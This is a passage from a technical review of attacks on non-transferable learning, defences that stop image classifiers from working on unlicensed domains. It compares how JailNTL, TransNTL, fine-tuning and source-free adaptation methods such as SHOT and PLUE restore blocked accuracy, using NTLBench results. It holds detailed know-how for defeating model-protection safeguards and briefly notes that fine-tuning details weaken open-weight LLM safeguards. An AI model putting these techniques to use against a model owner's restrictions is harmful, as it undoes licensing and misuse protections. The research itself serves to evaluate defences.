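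JailNTL's best VisDA score with the default network was low in absolute terms, at 25.4%. Chance is about 8%, since the dataset has twelve classes. Xiang and colleagues attribute the low score to the larger difference between the domains. Making a photograph resemble a computer-generated picture may require changing the background and lighting as well as the texture. The ordinary model also scores low on these photographs, which limits how much performance any attack could restore.

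On three other network designs, JailNTL reached between 49.2% and 68.2% on STL-10, and between 14.3% and 21.6% on the VisDA photographs. The attack does not seem to depend on one architecture, although the original NTL method resisted it noticeably better in a VGG network with batch normalisation (49.2%) than in the largest network tested (68.2%).

### How much the model's answers contribute

Xiang and colleagues also ran the attack without the two losses that use the model's outputs and then added each loss separately. The table shows accuracy on the blocked domain.

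| Authorised → blocked | Blocking method | Before attack | Translation alone | With confidence loss | With class-balance loss | Full JailNTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | Original NTL | 9.8% | 59.6% | 61.1% | 59.6% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | CUTI-domain | 9.0% | 64.0% | 64.3% | 64.0% | 64.7% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | Original NTL | 11.0% | 32.3% | 36.2% | 34.5% | 39.8% |
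| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | CUTI-domain | 9.9% | 37.2% | 38.0% | 41.3% | 43.5% |

In the first case, translation alone gained 49.8 of the 51.6 points. The supplement lists the protected model as an input to this version of the algorithm, but no training step queries it. The attacker can therefore build the translator offline from two sets of images, without contacting the service until the translator is ready.

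Translation alone accounted for less of the gain when the attacker had to make CIFAR-10 images look like STL-10 ones. It gained 21.3 of 28.8 points against the original NTL method and 27.3 of 33.6 against CUTI-domain, and the rest, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the total, came from using the model's answers. Xiang and colleagues attribute the difference to resolution, because STL-10 images contain detail that a translator has to add to a CIFAR-10 image.

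The same explanation suggests a simpler attack in the easy direction. A CIFAR-10 image enlarged from 32 to 64 pixels across is blurry, so making an STL-10 image resemble it may mostly require removing detail. Someone could try this without any training by shrinking each STL-10 image to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging it again. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of the 59.6% requires a learned translator.

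The learned version needs the cycle. In another set of runs, Xiang and colleagues removed parts of the translation stage but kept the losses based on the model's outputs.

| Authorised → blocked | Blocking method | Adversarial loss only | With reconstruction of blocked images | With both directions (full JailNTL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | Original NTL | 28.3% | 25.5% | 61.4% |
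| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | CUTI-domain | 14.9% | 49.2% | 64.7% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | Original NTL | 10.9% | 16.1% | 39.8% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | CUTI-domain | 10.0% | 11.3% | 43.5% |
| VisDA | Original NTL | 9.1% | 14.8% | 21.7% |
| VisDA | CUTI-domain | 8.5% | 17.3% | 25.4% |

When trained with only the adversarial loss, the translator badly damaged even authorised images, and the original NTL model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.6% to 23.4%. The translated images had roughly the right style, but the model could no longer recognise the objects in them. Matching the model's confidence and class balance could not fix this, because a model's predictions can be confident and balanced across classes but still wrong.

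Xiang and colleagues also mapped the model's internal features in two dimensions. Translated images lay close to authorised ones and away from untranslated blocked ones. This supports their account of how the attack gets past the block, but the maps are coloured by domain, so they do not show whether a translated image of a horse lies near other images of horses. The accuracy figures are better evidence of that.

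### Hiding the logits or limiting queries

An owner might respond by returning only the predicted label instead of the logits. The attacker could then no longer compute the confidence loss but could still compute the class-balance loss, which needs only labels. In the four cases the ablation covers, this restriction would lower the attacker's accuracy by between 0.7 and 5.3 points. Accuracy would fall from 61.4% to 59.6% and from 64.7% to 64.0% on STL-10, and from 39.8% to 34.5% and from 43.5% to 41.3% on CIFAR-10.

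Query limits would make the training feedback harder to obtain. An attacker who trains on 1,000 blocked images for 100 epochs, testing each image unchanged and with ten random patterns in every epoch, would send 1.1 million queries. Many would be nearly identical, so a service could easily notice them. But an attacker who uses translation alone needs no training feedback and sends only 1,000 queries to label the 1,000 images. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also obstruct paying customers.

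Because the offline version trains the translator without using the model, the same translator should work against any model with the same authorised domain, including the owner's next release. Retraining the model with a different block might not stop the attack.

CUTI-domain's results also cast doubt on the defence of training the network to fail on translated images. CUTI-domain already does something similar with an artificial domain, yet JailNTL reached higher accuracy against it than against the original NTL method on all three pairs. The artificial domain copies only simple statistics of authorised images, so a defence that used a full translator might do better. But better translations look more like authorised images, which makes them harder to block without also losing accuracy for legitimate users.

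This conflict arises because JailNTL uses an ability that the owner has to preserve. The model must recognise horses in CIFAR-10 images, and the attacker supplies STL-10 horses translated to look like CIFAR-10 images. The attack therefore provides little evidence about whether the model can still process untreated STL-10 images internally. Running an ordinary model on the same translated images would be a useful control. If it also scored about 61%, the block would no longer be affecting those images, and the remaining errors would come from the translator.

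### Combining translation with fine-tuning

An attacker who has the weights can add translated images to TransNTL's matching term, which needs no labels. Xiang and colleagues tested this against the original NTL method, again with 1% of the authorised data.

| Authorised → blocked | TransNTL | TransNTL with translated images | JailNTL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 27.2% | 30.5% | 61.4% |
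| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 37.7% | 44.1% | 39.8% |

The combination improves on TransNTL, as the paper says. But on STL-10 it recovered less than half as many points as JailNTL alone, so an attacker with the weights would do better to leave them unchanged and translate the images. On CIFAR-10 the combination outperformed either attack alone, but performance on the authorised domain fell by 11.2 points. An attacker could also fine-tune the model and then give it translated images, but the paper does not report a separate result for that.

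### What the attack depends on

JailNTL needs authorised images because its discriminator compares the translated images with them. Licensed users normally have some. An owner could make the attack harder by never giving out examples of authorised data, but customers who supply their own inputs already have them.

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the class-balance loss assumes evenly distributed classes in both domains. If 95% of the scans from a blocked hospital show healthy patients, the loss would push the translator to make some of them look diseased. They suggest omitting the loss in such cases and cite the ablation, where omitting it lowered performance by 0.3 to 5.5 points. The ablation used balanced data, though, so it measures the loss's contribution only when the assumption holds. The adversarial loss alone could cause a similar problem, because a discriminator can detect that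 healthy scans are too common among the translated images. An attacker without labels may not know that the balance differs.

In the reported tests, accuracy stayed stable on CIFAR-10 → STL-10 and on VisDA as the weights of the two output-based losses varied from 0.0001 to 0.5. CIFAR-10 → STL-10 is a weak test of sensitivity to these weights, because the losses contribute at most two points there. The tests did not include STL-10 → CIFAR-10, where the losses contribute more.

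Translation also requires the two domains to share their classes. It can obtain only the answers the model already gives on authorised data, so it could not have made SOPHON's ImageNette model classify CIFAR-10. Keeping the weights private is therefore still much more effective for preventing misuse on a new task than for licensing.

The experiments test JailNTL against the original NTL method and CUTI-domain with a known blocked domain, but not against source-only NTL, which trains the model to fail on many distorted versions of authorised images. An imperfect translation may look like one of those distortions and trigger the block. Hong and colleagues include three newer blocking methods in NTLBench, but they test them with attacks that change the model, so their results do not show how well those methods resist translation.

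In a blocking method from 2026, Luan and colleagues add several exits to a network and train it so that authorised images leave at a late stage, while blocked images leave early, before the network has formed useful features. This gives the two domains separate sets of weights, but the network still chooses an exit based on what it computes about the image. A translated image that passes for an authorised one might therefore reach the late exit and get a normal answer.

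## A shared benchmark of five blocking methods under fine-tuning

The tests so far used different networks, datasets and training settings, so their figures cannot be used to rank the blocking methods. NTLBench, which Hong and colleagues published with their survey in 2025, runs attacks against five methods under the same conditions. Its results confirm that TransNTL is widely effective, but two of them contradict the SOPHON paper.

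### What the software supports and what the paper reports

NTLBench's software covers five blocking methods, nine image datasets with more than 116 pairs of domains, five families of networks and fifteen attacks. With 116 pairs, that makes 43,500 combinations, in line with the paper's figure of more than 40,000 experimental configurations that a user could run. The paper reports attacks on only one dataset pair, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and one network, so its attack results cover 75 combinations, less than 0.2% of the total.

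The attacks fall into three groups according to the data they need. Five fine-tune the model on authorised images: TransNTL and four plain fine-tuning methods, which update either every weight or only the last layer, with or without first resetting that layer to random values. Another four apply the same plain methods to labelled blocked images. The remaining six are source-free domain adaptation (SFDA) methods, which use only unlabelled blocked images.

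The benchmark covers the original NTL method, CUTI-domain, SOPHON, H-NTL and CUPI-domain. H-NTL separates an image's content from its style. It trains the network to classify authorised images by their content and blocked images by their style, which should reveal little about the class. CUPI-domain, the successor to CUTI-domain, trains the network to give wrong answers on blocked images and can create substitutes for those images by giving authorised images random styles. Hong and colleagues included the methods that had public code. Non-Transferable Pruning, which did best against fine-tuning in its designers' tests, is not among them.

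The attack tests use VGG-13, an older network design, without batch normalisation, on images of 64 by 64 pixels. Hong and colleagues trained on 80% of each domain and split the rest equally between validation and testing. They trained each method for up to 50 epochs, tried five values of its settings and kept the one with the best overall performance score. Because they chose before any attack, the choice favoured settings that block well, whether or not they resist fine-tuning.

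The attacker could then train for up to 50 epochs on 10% of the training images, which is about 1,000 blocked images if the benchmark used all 13,000 labelled STL-10 images.

Blocking worked on most of the nine datasets but reduced accuracy on the authorised domain in the harder ones. On DomainNet, whose images range from photographs to quick sketches, an ordinary model scored 45.6% on the authorised domain, the H-NTL model 33.3% and the CUPI-domain model 0.8%. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 are a sensible pair for measuring restoration because four of the five methods lowered accuracy on the blocked domain by about 55 points there, more than on any other dataset.

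### Fine-tuning on authorised images

An ordinary VGG-13 scored 88.2% on the authorised domain and 65.7% on the blocked one. The table shows how close each attack brought the blocked models to 65.7%.

| Blocking method | Authorised domain, before attack | Blocked domain, before attack | Blocked domain, best plain fine-tuning | Blocked domain, TransNTL | Gap closed by TransNTL | Change on authorised domain after TransNTL (points) |
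|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original NTL | 83.9% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 44.3% | 62% | −2.2 |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1% | 10.7% | 10.9% | 61.0% | 91% | −3.8 |
| H-NTL | 87.2% | 9.9% | 16.2% | 63.7% | 96% | −1.0 |
| SOPHON | 69.5% | 24.8% | 38.1% | 60.1% | 86% | +14.3 |
| CUPI-domain | 86.0% | 11.3% | 11.4% | 60.6% | 91% | −2.9 |

Plain fine-tuning barely changed the accuracy of models protected by the original NTL method, CUTI-domain or CUPI-domain, much as in the designers' watermark tests. TransNTL restored most of the lost accuracy against all five methods, including three that Hong and colleagues had not attacked when they introduced it. For the two older methods, the figures are within six points of the earlier ones (49.7% and 62.3%), so the attack's success does not seem to come from one lucky run.

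SOPHON behaved differently from the rest. Plain fine-tuning on authorised images raised its blocked accuracy by up to 13.3 points and, in the same run, its authorised accuracy by 12.7 points. The network evidently still had a lot to learn about CIFAR-10, and what it learned carried over to STL-10, as it would in an ordinary model. SOPHON's training simulates attackers who fine-tune on blocked images, so it was not designed to prevent gains from fine-tuning on authorised ones.

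### Fine-tuning on labelled blocked images

The first five columns of figures below show blocked accuracy, and the last shows what the most successful version did to authorised accuracy.

| Blocking method | Before attack | All weights | Last layer reset, all weights | Last layer only | Reset last layer only | Authorised accuracy after the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original NTL | 9.9% | 17.6% | 37.8% | 10.2% | 9.6% | 23.9% |
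| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 8.8% | 15.9% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 13.3% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 53.3% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 84.7% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 72.9% | 68.5% | 24.5% | 16.8% | 68.0% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 58.4% | 53.1% | 11.0% | 12.1% | 51.9% |

No version of the attack was strongest against every method. Against H-NTL, the attack worked much better when the attacker kept the model's last layer (53.3%) than when the attacker reset it (10.4%). Resetting the layer worked better against the original NTL method, with 37.8% compared to 17.6% when the layer was kept. Testing only one of these versions would have made one of the two methods look much more robust than it is.

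These figures are probably well below what a capable attacker could achieve. TransNTL, which uses no blocked images, beat the best attack using labelled examples of the blocked task against four of the five methods, and by 45 points against CUTI-domain. Those labelled examples should help an attacker more than authorised images do, so the weaker results suggest that the labelled attack was poorly tuned.

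SOPHON's 72.9% accuracy exceeds the ordinary model's 65.7%, so at least some of it comes from new learning on the labels. NTLBench does not report what an ordinary model, or a network trained from scratch, would have reached with the same labelled images. Deng and colleagues also used STL-10 as a blocked domain, so their results offer a rough comparison. With 2,500 labelled images and a different network, training from scratch reached 46.3% and fine-tuning an ordinary model reached 71.7%. By that standard, NTLBench's SOPHON model hardly hindered the attacker.

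### When the attack ruins the model

No attack in the group raised CUTI-domain's accuracy on the blocked domain above 15.9%, the best apparent result in this comparison, but the run that reached 15.9% also cut its accuracy on the authorised domain from 85.1% to 13.3%. When the attacker updated all the weights without a reset, the network ended at 10.1% on the authorised domain and 8.8% on the blocked one, no better than guessing on either.

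The benchmark's overall performance score does not distinguish a model ruined in this way from one that was successfully attacked. The CUTI-domain model scores about 49 after its best attack and the SOPHON model about 48, although one is useless on STL-10 and the other labels 72.9% of it correctly. For this group of attacks, Hong and colleagues sensibly use blocked accuracy instead to identify the most serious threat.

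Whether a ruined model counts as a successful defence depends on the claim being made. This attacker failed because they wanted an STL-10 classifier and did not get one. The damage on CIFAR-10 does not hurt them, since they can keep a copy of the original weights. If every attempt to fine-tune a model on blocked data ended this way, the defence would meet the standard set by Deng and colleagues, who require only that fine-tuning take at least as many resources as training from scratch.

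One ruined network is weak evidence for such a general claim. When training leaves a network at chance on the task it is being trained for, something has usually gone wrong, often because the learning rate is too high. An attacker who saw this would lower the rate and start again. Ding and colleagues' attack on CUTI-domain, for instance, did far better at a lower learning rate. CUTI-domain's 15.9% therefore probably reflects a badly chosen attack more than a strong defence, though nobody has published the rerun on STL-10 that would confirm this.

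The extreme logits of CUTI-domain models might explain why these models break so easily. Large internal values can make an ordinary update destructive, especially in a network without batch normalisation to rescale them. This is also a conjecture, and the benchmark does not test it directly.

### What a new last layer could recover

Training only a reset last layer amounts to a linear probe of the network's features. For the original NTL method, CUTI-domain and H-NTL, the new layer scored between 9.6% and 9.7% on STL-10. The earlier layers have probably discarded the information in blocked images that distinguishes a horse from a truck.

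The attack could also have failed for other reasons. The training procedure seems sound, because a new last layer trained on authorised images brought the NTL model back to 84.2% on CIFAR-10. But SOPHON's new last layer reached only 16.8% on STL-10, below the 24.8% its old one had scored on the same features. The features therefore held more information than the new layer used, perhaps because the attacker had so few images.

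Earlier layers may still hold useful features even if the last layer receives none. TransNTL restored the NTL model to 44.3% without any STL-10 images, although its training on CIFAR-10 could have rebuilt some of that ability. Deng and colleagues also got a much better result from a new last layer on an NTL model, but they used a far larger network and roughly 25 times as many images, so the two results do not show whether blocking destroys the features in general.

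### Why SOPHON held in one test and fell in the other

In the SOPHON paper's main test, the protected models' accuracy stayed between 10.4% and 15.2% after fine-tuning on labelled blocked images. In NTLBench, accuracy with SOPHON reached 72.9%, the highest of any method. The two tests differ in at least six ways.

| Difference | Designers' main test | NTLBench | Evidence on its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
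| Network | CAFormer, 54 million weights | VGG-13 | A smaller VGG network also held in the designers' tests, at 18.0% |
| Domains | ImageNette and CIFAR-10, with different classes | CIFAR-10 and STL-10, with shared classes | SOPHON stayed below 20% with STL-10 blocked and ImageNette authorised; no comparison isolates shared classes |
| Attacker's labelled images | Half the training set, or 25,000 | 10% of the training set, or about 1,000 | Fewer images should make the attack weaker |
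| Optimiser | Momentum | Not stated for the attacks | Adam and Adadelta reached 75.6% and 78.8% in the designers' longer runs |
| Training length | 20 epochs, 5,000 updates | Up to 50 epochs, probably fewer updates | The defence still held after 20,000 updates with Momentum |
| Accuracy before the attack | 96.2% authorised, 10.0% blocked | 69.5% authorised, 24.8% blocked | Untested |

Neither the network nor the blocked dataset alone explains the conflicting results, because Deng and colleagues changed each separately and SOPHON still resisted fine-tuning, though they did not change both together. The amount of data and the length of training don't explain the conflict either. With about 1,000 images, 50 epochs come to fewer than 5,000 updates at any batch size much above ten, so the benchmark's attacker apparently had less data and less training but still did far better.

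The strongest direct evidence is for the optimiser, since changing it was enough to defeat SOPHON in its designers' own experiments. But that attack was slow. With Adam, the protected network was still at 10.0% after ten epochs, or 2,500 updates. At the batch size of 32 that Hong and colleagues used for TransNTL, the whole NTLBench attack would have lasted about 1,600 updates. A change of optimiser could have contributed, but it probably does not explain such a quick collapse.

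The best remaining explanation is that the benchmark attacked a SOPHON model whose training had not finished. Before the attack, the model's accuracy on authorised images was almost 19 points below the ordinary model's, whereas the VGG version built by SOPHON's designers scored 91.2% on its authorised domain. SOPHON had cut accuracy on blocked images only to 24.8%, while the other four methods had cut it to between 9.9% and 11.3%. A little fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 then raised SOPHON's accuracy on authorised images by as much as 13.9 points, which would be surprising in a fully trained network. In the benchmark paper, Hong and colleagues remark that SOPHON needs an extremely high number of training epochs, yet they allowed every method at most 50.

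The shared classes could also be responsible. With CIFAR-10 and STL-10, SOPHON has to keep the network good at recognising horses in one dataset while making horses in the other hard to learn. ImageNette has no horses, so the designers' main test involved no such conflict. Shared classes do not always prevent SOPHON from establishing a block. In NTLBench, it cut blocked accuracy to 9.9% on handwritten and printed digits and to 10.9% on VisDA. NTLBench reports no attacks on those blocks, so it is unknown whether they would survive fine-tuning.

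Both explanations remain conjectures, but SOPHON's code is public, so a fairly simple experiment could distinguish them. It would involve training SOPHON on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 until it matches the other methods on both domains, then repeating the attack with several optimisers. If the defence held with Momentum, unfinished training would be the likely cause of the benchmark result.

An equal limit on training is still a reasonable rule for a benchmark, since needing far more computation is a drawback for a defence's owner. The 72.9% figure describes SOPHON after limited training and should not replace the designers' figures for a fully trained model, which show that an attacker can defeat SOPHON with the right optimiser and enough time. The two papers disagree mainly about how easy that is.

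### Why the original NTL method did better here

For the original NTL method, the results disagree in the opposite direction. Deng and colleagues restored it to between 84.4% and 86.7% by updating all its weights, about what an ordinary model reached after the same fine-tuning. The best attack using labelled data in NTLBench restored it to only 37.8%.

The amount of training alone may explain this. In the designers' test, the NTL model was at 11.7% after one epoch, or 250 updates, when the attacker kept its last layer, and at 38.1% when the attacker reset it. The corresponding final figures in NTLBench are 17.6% and 37.8%. At a batch size of 200, the benchmark's attack would also have lasted about 250 updates. The match could be a coincidence, because the networks and datasets differ and the benchmark's batch size is uncertain, but it is what one would expect if the benchmark stopped the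 attack just as it was beginning to work.

Sample size probably matters as well, as Ding and colleagues argued, and 1,000 images may be too few to repair the network.

The difference in networks could also have affected the result, since CAFormer is much larger than VGG-13 and may better tolerate large changes to its weights. This is a guess, because no study has run the same NTL attack on both. The VGG network's authorised accuracy fell from 83.9% to 13.9% when the attacker kept the last layer, which suggests that the network was breaking down, as it did with CUTI-domain. Two other groups defeated the original NTL method with labelled blocked data, so the 37.8% is better read as a minimum than as a sign of partial robustness.

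### Changing one thing at a time

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, ran the kind of controlled comparison that these clashes call for, though on other defences. They tested four "immunization" methods, which alter a public model so that it resists fine-tuning for a harmful purpose, and changed one part of the attack at a time. Their main measure is the share of the usual result that the protection takes away:

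protection = 100 × (unprotected model after fine-tuning − protected model after fine-tuning) / unprotected model after fine-tuning

If an unprotected model reaches 80% after fine-tuning and a protected one reaches 60%, the protection is 25. Zero means no protection, and a negative value means the protected model learned the harmful task better than the unprotected one.

Two of the methods, IMMA and CLAMP, were meant to stop an image generator from learning a particular artist's style. For generators, the measure uses the similarity between generated pictures and the artist's work instead of accuracy. The table averages the published results over five artists.

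| Change to the attack | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Learning rate ten times higher | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Starting weights rescaled | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| Other training pictures and captions, with small changes to the pixels | 6.2 | 15.5 |

The rescaling changes only the starting point for fine-tuning, yet the model loses more than half of its average protection. The generator's attention layers multiply pairs of weight matrices together, so an attacker can multiply one matrix in each pair by ten and divide the other by ten without changing any output. During fine-tuning, an update to the smaller matrix then has ten times the effect it would have had without rescaling, and an update to the larger one has a tenth of the effect.

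This makes it plausible that SOPHON's unusual starting point mattered in NTLBench. But two networks with the same accuracy before an attack can resist it very differently, so a better-trained SOPHON model would not necessarily be more robust.

Li and colleagues also tested defenders who adapt. Using the attacker's higher learning rate during immunization did not restore the protection. Similarly, SOPHON failed against Adam, even though its own training used that optimiser. On image classifiers, an attacker could improve accuracy by making small, calculated changes to their own training images. With CLAMP and a set of flower photographs, this raised the protected model's accuracy from 33.5% to 39.3%.

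Details that papers rarely mention can change a result. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) re-examined two defences for language models and found that shuffling the attacker's training data, or using a different implementation of the same fine-tuning procedure, could make them much less effective. The conflicting SOPHON results might therefore come from a detail that neither paper reports.

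### One pair of domains and one research team

The benchmark's attack tables give single scores with no measure of spread. With about 1,300 test images, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the scores of SOPHON, CUPI-domain and CUTI-domain after TransNTL are too close to rank the three methods. Scores from repeated attacks could differ by much more than 1.4 points, as Deng and colleagues found with Adagrad.

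The benchmark also uses small images and one old network, so its models differ greatly from those that companies want to protect. Its software supports newer designs such as vision transformers, but the paper reports no attacks on them. TransNTL's designers tested it separately on other datasets and networks, and those results also support it. The benchmark's single pair provides the only evidence so far of how well H-NTL and CUPI-domain withstand fine-tuning on blocked data.

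The benchmark's authors also have a stake in its results. Ziming Hong and Tongliang Liu helped to create TransNTL, the strongest attack on authorised data, and all three benchmark authors were among the five who wrote JailNTL (Xiang and colleagues). They know how to use TransNTL well and may have spent less effort on the plain fine-tuning attacks, which could partly explain why labelled blocked images did so little against some methods. There is no sign that they favoured their own defence, though. Hong and Liu also helped to design H-NTL, and TransNTL restored it more completely than it restored any other method.

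A preprint of the benchmark paper said that results for other networks and other amounts of data would follow, which would be directly relevant to both disagreements. The version in the 2025 conference proceedings has the same attack tables. Neither the additional results nor a replication by another team seems to have appeared by December 2026.

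## Unlabelled images from the blocked domain: adaptation methods used as attacks

An attacker who has images from the blocked domain but no labels for them cannot fine-tune a model in the usual way. Wang and colleagues predicted that adaptation methods would fail against NTL in this situation. Hong and colleagues first tested that prediction when they included six such methods in NTLBench. Most achieved little, but one raised a CUTI-domain model's accuracy on STL-10 from 10.7% to 63.8%, two percentage points below an ordinary model.

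### Tools made for honest users

Source-free domain adaptation (SFDA) adapts a trained model to a new domain using only unlabelled data from that domain. Researchers developed it for people who may have a model but not its training data. For example, a hospital might share a model but not its patients' scans, and a second hospital might want to adapt the model to its own scanner. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020) introduced SHOT, the oldest of the six methods in NTLBench, in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* They also note that models can be easier to transfer than data, since their VisDA model takes up 173 megabytes and its training images take up 7,885.

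An attacker with a blocked model's weights and a folder of unlabelled images has the same inputs as a legitimate user of source-free domain adaptation, so they can download existing code and run it. Litrico, Del Bue and Morerio (2023) acknowledge in *Guiding Pseudo-labels with Uncertainty Estimation for Source-free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that adaptation methods like theirs could be used inappropriately. These methods need white-box access, and in their standard form they assume both domains have the same classes.

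An honest user of these methods normally starts with a model that partly works. On the VisDA photographs, Liang and colleagues' unadapted model had an average accuracy of 46.6% across the classes, and SHOT raised this to 82.9%. A blocked model starts near chance and gives almost every image the same label, and none of these methods was designed to handle that.

### How SHOT works

SHOT divides the network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier, the last layer, which turns those numbers into class scores. It then adapts the model as follows:

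1. Freeze the classifier. Its weights reflect what each class looked like on the authorised domain, so SHOT tries to make the new images' features fit them.
2. Train the feature extractor to make each prediction confident.
3. At the same time, keep the predictions as a whole spread over the classes.
4. In each epoch, give every image a provisional label, called a pseudo-label, based on cluster centres, and train the feature extractor towards these labels too.

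The second and third steps use the information-maximisation loss:

L_IM = average of H(f(x)) − H(p̄)

Here f(x) is the model's class probabilities for image x, p̄ is the average of those probabilities over all the images, and H is entropy. The loss is lowest when each prediction is certain and the classes are equally common. With ten classes, this minimum is 0 − 2.30 = −2.30.

A model can reach the minimum and still be wrong, for instance by calling every horse a deer and every deer a horse. Pseudo-labels reduce this risk by using the way the images group together. For each class k, SHOT computes a centre from the features g(x), weighting each image by the model's probability for that class:

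c_k = Σ f(x)_k g(x) / Σ f(x)_k

Each image takes the label of the centre closest to it in direction. SHOT then recomputes each centre as the plain average of the images with that label, and assigns the labels again. The full loss adds the usual cross-entropy on the pseudo-labels ŷ:

L = L_IM + β × average of −log f(x)_ŷ

Liang and colleagues set β to 0.3 in most experiments. On Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in four visual styles, their unadapted models averaged 60.2% accuracy. Training for confidence alone lowered this to 55.5%, because it reinforced wrong answers. Adding the spread term raised it to 70.5%, and adding the pseudo-labels as well raised it to 71.8%.

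### Starting from a model that gives one answer

Suppose a blocked model with ten classes labels every STL-10 image "truck" with near certainty. The entropy of each prediction is already close to zero, so training for confidence can hardly lower it further. The spread H(p̄) is also close to zero, whereas balanced predictions would give ln 10, or about 2.30. Only the spread term rewards the model for giving other answers. The confidence term penalises the change, because a prediction has to become less certain as it moves from "truck" to "horse".

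The push can also be very weak. For every class other than "truck", both terms change the logit in proportion to the class's current probability, so a probability of one in a million gives a tiny gradient. If the model gives all images the same probabilities, the two terms cancel and this part of the loss produces no change. An escape therefore depends on small differences between images in the probabilities of the other classes.

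SHOT's cluster centres can amplify small differences in the probabilities of classes the model did not predict. If one image has a 0.001 probability of "horse" and another 0.0001, the first counts ten times as much towards the horse centre, even though the model labels both as trucks. According to the formula, the pseudo-labels can then cover several classes while the predictions cover only one. This helps the attacker only if these small probabilities are still related to what the images show.

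### What the other five methods add

*Exploiting the Intrinsic Neighborhood Structure for Source-free Domain Adaptation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces NRC, which trains the model to give similar images the same answer. It finds each image's nearest neighbours in feature space, and in one Office-Home test about 75% of these had the correct label. Neighbours are more reliable when each image is among the other's nearest, so NRC gives such pairs a weight of 1 and other neighbours 0.1. If a model calls everything a truck, neighbours already get the same answer, so the training signal must again come from a term that spreads predictions across classes.

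CoWA, introduced in *Confidence Score for Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2022), takes pseudo-labels from clusters of images and gives doubtful images little weight. An image's weight is how clearly it belongs to its cluster, multiplied by the model's probability for the pseudo-label. On a collapsed model, an image that clusters as a horse might have a clarity of 0.8 but a model probability of 0.0001 for "horse", which gives a weight of 0.00008. An image that clusters as a truck gets a high weight, but the model already labels it "truck", so its loss is almost zero. CoWA also blends pairs of images and their weights to make more use of doubtful images, but blending two tiny weights gives another tiny weight. Its loss also has no term that spreads predictions across classes.

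*Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaContrast, which takes pseudo-labels from a vote among each image's neighbours. It then trains the model to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy of the image. It also uses contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of two distorted copies of one image and pushes apart those of different images. It does not push apart images with the same pseudo-label, so that two images of horses, for example, are not separated. If every pseudo-label is "truck", this rule leaves no pairs to push apart, and the contrastive part stops working.

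Litrico and colleagues' method, PLUE, builds on AdaContrast and makes three main changes:

- It gives an image less weight when its neighbours disagree. The weight is 1 for a unanimous vote and about 0.37 for an even split over all classes.
- It skips pairs that have shared a pseudo-label at any time in the last few epochs, since the current label may be wrong.
- It trains only on what an image is not. If the vote says "truck", PLUE picks another class at random, such as "horse", and lowers its probability.

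On the VisDA photographs, neighbour voting alone reached 52.3%. Contrastive learning raised this to 78.9%, and PLUE's three changes together brought it to 90.0%.

*Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Frozen Multimodal Foundation Model* (Tang, Su and colleagues, 2023) presents DIFO, which adapts a model using outside knowledge from CLIP, a public model that matches images with text and can classify a picture from the class names alone. DIFO alternates between two steps. It first adjusts CLIP's text prompts so that CLIP's answers share as much information as possible with those of the model being adapted, and then trains that model to follow CLIP.

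### Thirty attacks and their results

NTLBench ran all six methods against all five blocking methods on the same pair of domains as its other attacks. Each cell gives accuracy on the blocked domain, with accuracy on the authorised domain in brackets. An ordinary model scored 65.7% on the blocked domain.

| Attack | Original NTL | CUTI-domain | H-NTL | SOPHON | CUPI-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
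| None | 9.9% (83.9%) | 10.7% (85.1%) | 9.9% (87.2%) | 24.8% (69.5%) | 11.3% (85.5%) |
| SHOT | 29.6% (63.0%) | 34.7% (35.3%) | 41.9% (86.6%) | **56.7%** (64.8%) | 11.3% (85.8%) |
| NRC | 19.8% (57.7%) | 35.5% (39.4%) | 12.1% (87.3%) | 55.6% (66.6%) | 12.2% (86.0%) |
| CoWA | 12.4% (81.1%) | 12.7% (84.0%) | 10.1% (87.2%) | 26.1% (69.2%) | 11.3% (85.7%) |
| AdaContrast | 9.8% (9.4%) | 10.0% (9.3%) | 12.1% (86.3%) | 33.4% (64.5%) | 11.3% (47.2%) |
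| PLUE | **52.8%** (71.5%) | **63.8%** (76.1%) | 20.1% (85.5%) | 41.1% (75.5%) | **43.6%** (82.4%) |
| DIFO | 9.2% (9.2%) | 9.2% (9.2%) | **42.1%** (85.0%) | 51.3% (56.3%) | 10.4% (48.4%) |
| Gap closed by the best attack | 77% | 97% | 58% | 78% | 59% |

Every defence failed against at least one attack, but 15 of the 30 attacks gained less than three points. Four of those 15 left the model at chance on both domains. PLUE was the only adaptation method that gained at least ten points against every defence.

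The best SFDA attack did better than TransNTL against the original NTL method and CUTI-domain, and worse against the other three. An attacker with no authorised images is therefore roughly as dangerous as one who has some, if they pick the right method.

As with TransNTL, the gap closed may overstate the recovery, because adaptation also improves ordinary models and the benchmark does not report by how much. If PLUE could raise an ordinary model to 80% on STL-10, the gap closed for CUTI-domain would fall from 97% to 77%.

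The test may also have understated the threat. The attacker had about 1,000 images, but unlabelled images are easy to collect, and Liang and colleagues suggest that SHOT needs a fairly large set. On the other hand, STL-10's classes are equally common, which helps every method with a spread term, just as it helps JailNTL's class-balance loss.

### Why the results differ so much

NTLBench reports the scores without investigating their causes, so the explanations here are conjectures. CoWA, which gained at most 2.5 points against any defence, is the easiest to explain. Its weights would leave a collapsed model with almost nothing to learn from.

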